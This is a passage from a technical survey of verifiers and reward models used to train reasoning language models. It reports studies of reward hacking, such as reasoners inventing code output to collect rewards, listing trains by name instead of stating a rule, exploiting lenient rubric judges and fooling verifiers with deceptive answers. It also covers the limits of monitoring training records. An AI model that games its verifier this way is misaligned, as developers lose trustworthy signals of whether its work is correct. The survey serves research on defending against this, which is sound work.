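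The two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used the large process reward model in place of human annotators to label solutions for smaller reward models. All the smaller models saw the same solutions, but with different labels:

- Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size.
- Labels for the whole solution, also from the large model, came second.
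- Labels from checking the final answer came last.

Part of the outcome reward model's disadvantage therefore comes from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the rest comes from training labels that don't show where the mistake is. The researchers did not train the reasoner with any of these reward models, so their results apply to choosing among solutions, not to reinforcement learning.

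Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and lowering one to 0.3 gives 0.25. But 100 steps at 0.98 give 0.13, so multiplying penalises long solutions. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this, but a solution with five doubtful steps can score the same as one with a single doubtful step.

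### Step labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human annotators with sampling. From the end of each step, a second model finishes the solution $N$ times, and a program checks the final answers. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. Here is an example with eight continuations:

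| Step | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the primes below 20 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 10 + 7 = 17 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 17 + 11 = 27 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 27 + 13 = 40 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The third step is wrong, but its hard label is 1 because one continuation corrected the mistake. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the chance that at least one recovers is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. This may explain why the hard labels matched human labels on 86% of 160 test steps with four continuations, but on fewer steps when more continuations were used.

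The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If continuations from a correct step succeed only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight will fail and the step will get a label of 0. The soft label measures the chance of success from that point, and only indirectly whether the step is correct. VinePPO estimates the same chance of success instead of using a value model.

Despite this noise, the labels were useful in reinforcement learning. *Math-Shepherd* trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using PPO with a reward after every step. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards added about two points. On 500 MATH problems, choosing solutions with the process reward model was more accurate than a majority vote before this training (37.3% against 35.1%) but less accurate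 afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). *Math-Shepherd* suggests that the fixed verifier was no longer good enough for the improved reasoner. A later section covers verifiers that are updated during the reasoner's training.

### DeepSeek's objections to process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* raises three objections to process reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, their correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the reasoner can exploit the verifier's errors, which is called reward hacking, and retraining the verifier to prevent this takes more compute and complicates training. Because reward hacking also affects outcome reward models, DeepSeek used neither kind for R1-Zero.

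Other evidence counted against the process reward models of the time. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that they generalised poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. The reward models also did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared outcome and process verifiers in 14 domains, and its results contradict the common assumption that process verifiers are better.

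Later work has addressed the first two objections more successfully than the third. *VeriLogic* makes the model write marked parts, which avoids having to find steps in free text. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation in a solution against its declared input and output types. This needs no step labels or learned judge, but a type check can only detect results of the wrong form. For example, if an operation should return a list of whole numbers, any list of whole numbers passes, even if the numbers are wrong.

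*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label steps at scale, then trains a verifier on those labels to check proofs written in ordinary language. These labels depend less on human judgment or on continuations that succeed by luck, but the verifier is still a learned model that a reasoning model could exploit.

### Verifiers that write out their judgment

A generative verifier writes a critique $c$ and then a verdict $v$, such as "correct" or "incorrect". SFT trains it to reproduce example critiques and verdicts:

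$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(\phi) = -\log \pi_\phi(c, v \mid q, o)
$$

The examples usually come from a stronger model or from the verifier itself. V and colleagues explain that developers often keep only critiques that lead to the right verdict. This filter is weaker than the one for mathematics solutions, because a verifier that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time. Some projects therefore also filter the critiques for logical consistency.

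Reinforcement learning can train a verifier without anyone supplying the critiques. The verifier judges a solution whose correctness is already known and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 otherwise. An algorithm such as GRPO then updates the verifier. A critique with the right verdict gets the full reward even if its reasoning is bad.

A verifier can write a critique before giving its verdict, and the probability of the word "correct" in that verdict can serve as a score. Writing the critique first lets the verifier work through its checks, for example by recalculating 17 + 11 and comparing the result with the solution, whereas a verifier that returns only a score has to do all its checking in a single prediction. A chain of thought helps a reasoner for the same reason.

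Developers can also sample several critiques and take a majority vote of their verdicts. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote of five is right 94% of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

ThinkPRM, one of the verifiers in the survey by V and colleagues, is a reasoning model fine-tuned on synthetic step-by-step checks. On several mathematics benchmarks, it did better than verifiers that return only scores, while using 1% of the step labels in PRM800K. This suggests that the reasoning model already had much of the ability to check solutions before fine-tuning.

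### Answers that rules cannot match

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested how much the verifier matters when answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. Their dataset, Principia, has about 249,000 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics. Rule-based matching often fails on such answers. In one case, the program math-verify did not recognise that −4ni and −4in are equal.

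The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and three verifiers that each compared the model's answer with a reference. They trained once on Principia and once on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly simple answers. The averages below cover tests whose answers are mathematical objects, multiple-choice options or numbers.

| Verifier | Average after DeepScaleR | Average after Principia | AIME 2024 after Principia |
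|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| math-verify (fixed rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 | 5.5 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (general-purpose model) | 30.5 | 31.8 | 22.7 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simple answers but was crucial for mathematical objects. The AIME results are especially convincing because the test problems have whole-number answers, so the drop to 0.4% can't come from a judge misreading complicated formulas.

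The researchers also compared verifiers on 168 answers that people had labelled. The small general-verifier agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, and math-verify only 6%. The researchers chose answers on which math-verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, so 6% is not its normal accuracy. The general-verifier did much better on this test but led to a worse reasoner, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well a verifier will work in training.

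GPT-OSS-120B also supplied the reference answers, which were those it gave in at least five of eight attempts. Some may therefore be wrong, and the verifier would probably share those mistakes. Another option is to train on problems from the same subjects that have numerical answers. When Aggarwal and colleagues did this, the average score was 31.2, nearly as high as when the answers were mathematical objects. But on the tests that required such objects, the score was 27.3 instead of 29.7.

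### Training without a checkable answer

An essay or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to match. One option is to have a language model score it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In a simple version, the judge gives each criterion a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$
R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}
$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of the criterion. Suppose a summary of a medicine leaflet should state the dose (weight 3), name the main side effect (weight 2) and stay under 100 words (weight 1). A short summary that omits the side effect gets 4/6, or 0.67. If it also invents a second dose, the reward stays the same unless the judge counts this against one of the criteria.

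Aggarwal and colleagues instead trained a judge to reason and compare several responses without a written rubric. They trained it by reinforcement learning on judgments with known answers, then used its comparisons to reward another model. They report better results than with a reward model that only gives scores, including on instruction-following tasks that have no checkable answer. They suggest that such a judge applies its own criteria as it reasons.

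Another approach needs a reference answer but no judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, have the model write a chain of thought $z$, then compute how probable it makes each token of the reference answer $y^*$:

$$
c_i = \pi_\theta(y^*_i \mid q, z, y^*_{<i}), \qquad R(z) = f(c_1, \dots, c_T)
$$

The function $f$ combines the token probabilities into one reward. The table shows four versions of $f$ for a reference answer of four tokens. Without a chain of thought, the model gives the first three tokens a probability of 0.9 each and the last 0.05. One chain of thought raises the last probability to 0.5. Another raises the first three to 0.99 but leaves the last at 0.05.

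| Reward | Used by | No chain of thought | Helps with the hard token | Helps with the easy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | JLB | −3.31 | −1.01 | −3.03 |
| Product | VeriFree | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.049 |
| Average | RLPR | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean | Wang and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Helping with the easy tokens improves the reward 60% as much as helping with the hard one under the plain average, but about 10% as much under the geometric mean. Wang and colleagues found that the plain average can lead to collapse, in which the model writes trivial or empty chains of thought. They also tried weighting each token by how improbable it was without reasoning. In every version of their method, a chain of thought earns a reward only if it does better than writing none.

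They trained Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 questions and answers, and report better results than with SFT or the three earlier methods. But like the SFT loss, the reward depends on one wording of the answer. The method never scores an answer that the model writes itself, so it can't reward one that is better than the reference.

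## What happens when the verifier is wrong?

A verifier can accept a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The harm depends largely on whether the reasoner can learn to cause these errors. Random errors, which occur regardless of what a solution contains, mostly slow learning. But if the errors depend on a solution's format or wording, the reasoner can learn to write whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

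### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to the solutions it accepts and 0 to the rest. Let $t$ be its true-positive rate, the share of correct solutions it accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts. If its errors are random, a correct solution earns $t$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$, so the average gap is

$$
\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{wrong}] = t - f
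$$

A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. If the reasoner solves a problem with probability $p$, its average reward is $pt + (1-p)f$. Subtracting this baseline gives the average advantages:

$$
\bar{A}_{\text{correct}} = (1-p)(t-f), \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -p\,(t-f)
$$

These advantages equal those from a perfect verifier multiplied by $t-f$. The average update still favours correct solutions when $t > f$, but it favours wrong ones when $t < f$. When $t = f$, the rewards carry no information about correctness.

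Suppose the reasoner succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a problem, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts nine of the 10 correct ones and nine of the 90 wrong ones, so half of all rewarded solutions are wrong. Training can still work because the other 81 wrong solutions get no reward. Subtracting the average reward of 0.18 gives accepted solutions an advantage of +0.82 and rejected ones −0.18. The average advantage is then +0.72 for correct solutions and −0.08 for wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give +0.90 and −0.10, so the verifier's errors shrink both averages by 20%.

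GRPO loses more in this example because it also divides by the standard deviation, which the false positives raise from 0.30 to 0.38. The average advantage of a correct solution falls by 38%, from 3.0 to about 1.9.

This division may also explain a disagreement about which errors are worse. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a programming experiment with a gap of 0.3. The reasoner scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on GSM8K in which false negatives did more damage. False positives increase the standard deviation on hard problems, where most rewards are 0, while false negatives increase it on easy problems, where most rewards are 1. GSM8K is easy for many current models, so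 both results could be right.

### How much noise is harmless?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems. The reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of solutions. The table compares their results with others from *Checking the Checkers*. The studies use different tests and measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

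| Errors introduced | Model and task | Rate | Loss compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results in a group reversed | Qwen3 8B, programming | 20% | Less than 1 point |
| All results in a group reversed | Qwen3 8B, programming | 30% | 2 points |
| All rewards for a question reversed | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% | 3.8 points |
| All rewards for a question reversed | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% | Collapse |
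| Single solutions or test results reversed | Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, programming | 10% | 3.0 to 4.6 points |
| Reference answers replaced with the model's own wrong answers | Five mathematics benchmarks | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Reference answers replaced with the model's own wrong answers | Five mathematics benchmarks | 100% | 9.8 points |

Reversing every reward in a group does little harm because it only changes the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is $(1-2\epsilon)A$, or $0.6A$ at a rate of 20%. Reversing rewards individually also creates differences where none existed. If each reward in a group of eight correct solutions has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one will be. If exactly one is, that correct solution gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of zero.

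*Checking the Checkers* reconciles the claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough with the claim that noisy data is destructive. The first claim is based on randomly reversed rewards, and the second on wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes. Other differences in results are harder to explain. Reversing 30% of rewards leaves a gap of 0.4 between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers, which should only slow learning, yet the Llama model collapsed. In another study, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed training length and a KL penalty but no clipping, and restoring the clip recovered about 6 points. With a KL penalty, training can settle where the weakened reward balances the penalty, so training for longer may not recover the lost points.

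The evidence therefore doesn't establish a generally safe error rate. Even the result at 20% is uncertain, since Plesner and colleagues give a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best validation reward was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. A judge's errors depend on its input, so its error rate is less useful for predicting what will happen in training.

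### Errors the reasoner can find

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two reasoners, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, to add decimal numbers. Random errors mostly delayed learning, even at rates of 20% and 50%. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the reasoners learned to avoid that format.

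Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every solution then earned the same reward, and learning stopped. In other runs, the verifier accepted any solution that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opener, the reasoner added it but still calculated mostly correctly, and pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was the name of a programming language, the reasoner learned to write code and invent its output, and pass@1 fell to 0.6%. Invented output always earned the reward while real calculation sometimes failed, so GRPO reinforced the invention.

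The damage depended on how often the word appeared at the start of training and how much more reward solutions earned with the word than without it, not simply on the number of errors. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more errors, caused only a plateau. This is probably because a model aiming for the middle of a one-sided range moves away from the right answer.

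### When a more accurate verifier trains a worse reasoner

The same problem occurs with verifiers that nobody has deliberately damaged. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics verifiers on 8,000 solutions, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. More than 99% of the answers that rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. But on solutions from a strong reasoning model, they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They rejected answers that were equivalent to the reference answer but written in a different form. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more varied answers.

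The researchers then had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected, and used this combined verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. The Qwen model averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer.

Next they fine-tuned the small verifier to judge answers better. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. After about 450 training steps, the reward from this verifier suddenly rose while GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoner fell. The verifier was accepting single symbols and meaningless text from the reasoner. Even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6. The fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary answers, so the verifier's improvement on such answers did not show how it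 would handle meaningless ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested how often verifiers accepted deliberately deceptive answers. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were much easier to fool than xVerify, a model trained to return a verdict directly. General-verifier had the best recall on ordinary answers but accepted up to 28.5% of some kinds of deceptive ones, which may be why it produced a poor reasoner in the experiment of Aggarwal and colleagues. When the larger version of xVerify was used in training, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. The verifier without fine-tuning was also easy to fool, yet the reasoner trained with it never exploited this, so one successful run doesn't prove that a verifier is safe.

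### Rewards that cover only part of the task

A verifier can also run its check correctly and still reward the wrong thing, if the check leaves out part of the goal. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the problem, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, so that only a general rule would still pass.

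On 1,000 problems, GPT-5 gave 4 such answers and the smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models that the researchers believe were trained without reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gave none, though for closed models the researchers are guessing about the training. In a controlled experiment, which is better evidence, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming check. With the usual verifier, the two scores separated after about 250 steps and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the scores did not separate.

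A reward model for general helpfulness caused a similar problem at DeepSeek. A graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows the helpfulness reward rising over about 700 training steps while pass@1 on Codeforces programming problems falls. This fits DeepSeek's decision to limit preference-based rewards to the end of DeepSeek-R1's training.

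Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate a judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They measured what share, by weight, three frontier models unanimously rejected:

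| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise during training is better evidence of reward hacking than the high starting values alone, because a modest false-positive rate can make a large share of credits wrong when few responses deserve them, as in the earlier example. The weak judge often gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left a required claim unstated, or merely mentioned the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as often.

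Quality declined even with the strong judge. After medical training with this judge, frontier judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The researchers have not shown that this imbalance caused the decline, and they ran each setup only once.

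### Can developers predict the damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues used a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that determined the decision. A program could find every minimal set of features that guaranteed the decision. They created seven kinds of flawed verifier, trained the model with each for 150 steps, and also scored every explanation with the exact check.

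Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it picks the worse of two explanations. The model's true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731. The table gives the average where there were two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0% | 0.87 |
| Unaware of one rule | 2–4% | 0.86 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.66 |
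| Checks that no needed feature is missing | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks that the named features guarantee the decision | 21% | 0.65 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

The two verifiers that checked only whether the reasons were complete were optimistic, meaning they scored explanations too high on average. The model exploited them by naming unnecessary features. The verifier that checked only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, but it did less damage because almost every decision was correct. All solutions in a group therefore usually got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

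A simple formula fits the loss in true score compared with exact rewards:

$$
\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u
$$

Here $s$ is the selection error on training problems, and $u$ is the share of steps in which rewards within a group differ. The fitted $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the predicted loss is 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

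The researchers fitted this formula after the first set of runs, and its numbers did not replicate with different software and models. The verifier that checked whether the named features guaranteed the decision reduced performance by 0.22 in the original runs but only by 0.02 to 0.10 in the repeats. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage than others with the same selection error. An audit before training can therefore identify risky verifiers but can't yet predict how much they will reduce performance.

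### Why the training record is not enough

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a fixed verifier that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones. They ask when the wrong share of accepted solutions, $q$, grows. In an idealised version of training with exact gradients, it grows when

$$
(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0
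$$

$G$, $H$ and $N$ stand for correct solutions, accepted errors and rejected solutions. Each $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that group more likely. The first term is positive if learning to write correct solutions instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct solutions. It can also be negative, which holds the errors back. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when errors initially made up 10% of accepted solutions. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

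Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on detecting verifier errors. Suppose the verifier gives identical rewards in two cases, but every accepted solution is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The solutions, rewards and updates then have the same probabilities in both cases, so a monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish them. No method that relies only on the record, including a penalty on large updates, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct solutions. Such a guarantee requires outside information about correctness.

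### Which remedies help?

**Audits** provide this information. Moya and colleagues check some accepted solutions and add a correction that makes the errors they find less likely. They remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows, so any probability lost by accepted errors goes to correct solutions. They tested this method on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The task made both cheating and auditing unusually easy, because every prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass, the model had practised such answers during SFT, and the audits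 were always right. Audits of long proofs or medical advice would be slower and less reliable.

**Stronger judges** greatly reduced false credit in the rubric experiment, but they cannot enforce criteria that the rubric leaves out. Developers also need to test judges on deceptive answers, not only ordinary ones. *Checking the Checkers* fine-tuned a judge on known exploits. This prevented all eight collapses that the original judge's false positives had caused, but a new search still found text that fooled the improved judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. Another option is to keep updating the verifier as the reasoner changes, which the next section covers.

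**Early stopping** limits the damage if developers know when to stop. With the weak medical judge, performance on an independent health benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. Developers couldn't have seen this decline in the training reward, which kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier judges' scores. This doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee for every possible definition of correctness. The signal can still work when the model's interpretation of the rubric is related to quality, but it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

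**Mixing checked and judged rewards** is only as reliable as the weaker of the two. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier judged only answers that the rules had rejected, but the reasoner could still exploit it because a single wrong acceptance earned the full reward. *Checking the Checkers* cites a safer arrangement, in which a process reward model scores solutions only when every solution in a group fails the answer check, so its score is never compared with the reward for a correct answer.

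Developers can also alternate between a verifier that is easy to run and one they trust. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect verifier at every tenth step let runs that would have plateaued keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the reasoner kept writing the word that the flawed verifier rewarded.

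## Does training a separate verifier alongside the reasoner help?

A verifier frozen before reinforcement learning begins has been trained only on solutions that models wrote before then. During reinforcement learning, the reasoner moves towards whatever the verifier scores highly, including wrong solutions that it overrates. Eventually the verifier has to score solutions unlike any in its training data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured this effect in visual models, where a frozen verifier's scores agreed less and less with an external panel's as training moved the generator away from its starting point.

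Co-training updates the verifier as the reasoner changes. Updated verifiers have done better than frozen ones in direct comparisons, but these comparisons used small models. Updates work best when the new labels come from an outside check of correctness, and can fail when the verifier generates the labels itself.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The 2024 paper that introduced GRPO already included a version with an updated reward model, called iterative GRPO. Each round goes as follows:

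1. The current reasoner becomes the reference model for the KL penalty.
2. GRPO trains the reasoner for a set number of steps with the current reward model.
3. The reward model continues its training on the reasoner's latest solutions, mixed with 10% of data from earlier rounds.

The old data presumably helps the reward model keep what it has already learned. Two rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on both benchmarks tested, mostly in the first round. But each round also replaced the reference model, which let the reasoner move further from its starting point without a penalty. The gains may therefore not come entirely from the new reward model.

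In 2025 Cui and colleagues introduced PRIME, which updates its verifier throughout reinforcement learning. *RL Tango* (2025) describes this verifier as a process reward model that computes its scores from token probabilities. It trains on the reasoner's current solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer was right, so nobody has to label individual steps.

*RL Tango* argues that PRIME's supervised training limits how well the verifier can reason about a solution, and that its fixed scores are easy to exploit because the same text always earns the same reward. The paper instead uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier that writes out its judgment. Sampling the judgment makes the reward vary, but this alone is weak protection against exploitation, because a phrase that fools the verifier in 80% of samples still raises the average reward.

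### How RL Tango trains two models

The reasoner in *RL Tango* is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, fine-tuned to write its solutions in marked steps. The verifier is a general Qwen model of the same size that starts out weaker at mathematics. After 40 updates to the verifier alone, training repeats this cycle:

1. The reasoner gets three updates. For each, it writes five solutions to every question in the batch. A program checks the final answers, and the verifier judges each step as correct or incorrect.
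2. The verifier gets one update. It writes five critiques of one solution to each question. A critique earns 1 if its final verdict agrees with the answer check, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format.

In a solution with $K$ steps, each step earns $1/K$ if the verifier judges it correct and $-1/K$ if not, so writing more steps doesn't increase the maximum total. The program normalises these scores across the group and adds them up from each step to the end, as in the process-reward version of GRPO. It then combines the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage:

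$$
\hat{A}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\hat{A}^{\text{step}}_t
$$

Suppose one of the five solutions is correct, so each wrong one has an outcome advantage of −0.5. Every solution has four steps, and the verifier accepts half of all the steps in the group, which makes the normalised scores +1 and −1. For a wrong solution that goes astray at its third step, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives:

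| Step | Verifier's judgment | Step advantage | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | −0.45 |
| 2 | Correct | −1 | −0.55 |
| 3 | Incorrect | −2 | −0.65 |
| 4 | Incorrect | −1 | −0.55 |

The mistake gets the largest penalty, but the differences are small. They almost disappear by the end of training, because $\alpha$ decays from 0.1 to 0.001 to limit reward hacking. The answer check then determines nearly all of the reward.

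Most of the reasoner's early solutions are wrong, so a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is usually right, and in early tests the verifier soon did this. The researchers therefore weight the verifier's advantages in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions in each class, correct and incorrect. If 10 of 100 solutions are correct, a critique of a correct solution counts three times as much as a critique of a wrong one, so the correct solutions carry a quarter of the total weight instead of a tenth.

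The verifier learns to find some mistakes even though it is trained without labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with marked errors, it scored 43.9 on average. An instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 32.6, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.7.

### How large is the gain?

The table compares plain GRPO with GRPO plus the co-trained verifier, after 200 updates to the reasoner:

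| Benchmark | GRPO | With RL Tango |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Average | 37.0 | 46.1 |

On the 2025 AIME, the model solved six problems instead of three, which the paper highlights as a doubling of accuracy. The two AIME exams and the 40-problem AMC account for 70% of the gain in the average, and on these three tests together the model solved 11 more problems out of 100. It answered each problem only once, so several of those 11 could be due to chance. The gains of about seven points on the larger benchmarks are better evidence. On MATH-500 alone, the model solved 34 more problems. A lucky run is also unlikely because adding the verifier raised the average by more than nine points when the researchers replaced GRPO with either RLOO or REINFORCE++, which normalises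 rewards across the whole batch.

*RL Tango*'s lead over PRIME is less certain. After 300 updates with the same base model and training data, *RL Tango* averaged 49.5 and a reproduction of PRIME averaged 44.8. About 85% of this difference comes from seven problems on the AMC and the 2025 AIME.

These comparisons also leave out much of the verifier's compute. The paper reports that its method matched GRPO's final MATH-500 accuracy after 60 reasoner updates instead of 200, a 3.3-fold speedup. But the verifier also writes a critique of every solution. For each slot in the batch, one cycle generates 15 solutions and 15 critiques for three reasoner updates, then one solution and five critiques for the verifier's update. That is 36 texts, compared with 15 for three updates of plain GRPO. Including the verifier's initial training, 60 reasoner updates take about 960 texts per slot, while 200 updates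 of plain GRPO take 1,000. This estimate is rough because the texts differ in length, but it suggests that most of the claimed speedup disappears when the verifier's compute is included.

By the same count, the full 200 updates come to about 2,640 texts. A fairer test would run plain GRPO for more than 500 updates.

None of this shows whether the verifier needs to keep learning, so the researchers tested that on a simpler task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model joins the last letters of a list of words. The reasoner did best when both models were learning. When the reasoner was frozen, the verifier improved at first and then stopped improving. When the verifier was frozen, the reasoner made no progress for 20 steps and ended up doing worse than with plain GRPO, which had no verifier.

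However, the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment shows only that a bad verifier does harm. It doesn't test whether a good verifier becomes less accurate as the reasoner changes. The researchers could have tested this by freezing the final co-trained verifier and using it to train a new reasoner.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and proofs without an answer key

Rewarding a verifier only for its verdict doesn't prevent it from reasoning badly. In one example from *RL Tango*, the task is to count the whole numbers $n$ for which an expression with logarithms is a real number. The verifier correctly rejected the reasoner's answer of 1,000, but its own count was 899 instead of 901 because it left out $n = 1$ and $n = 100$.

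This matters more for proofs, where there is often no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the flaws it finds and predicts the score. Its reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the expert's, provided that it follows the required format.

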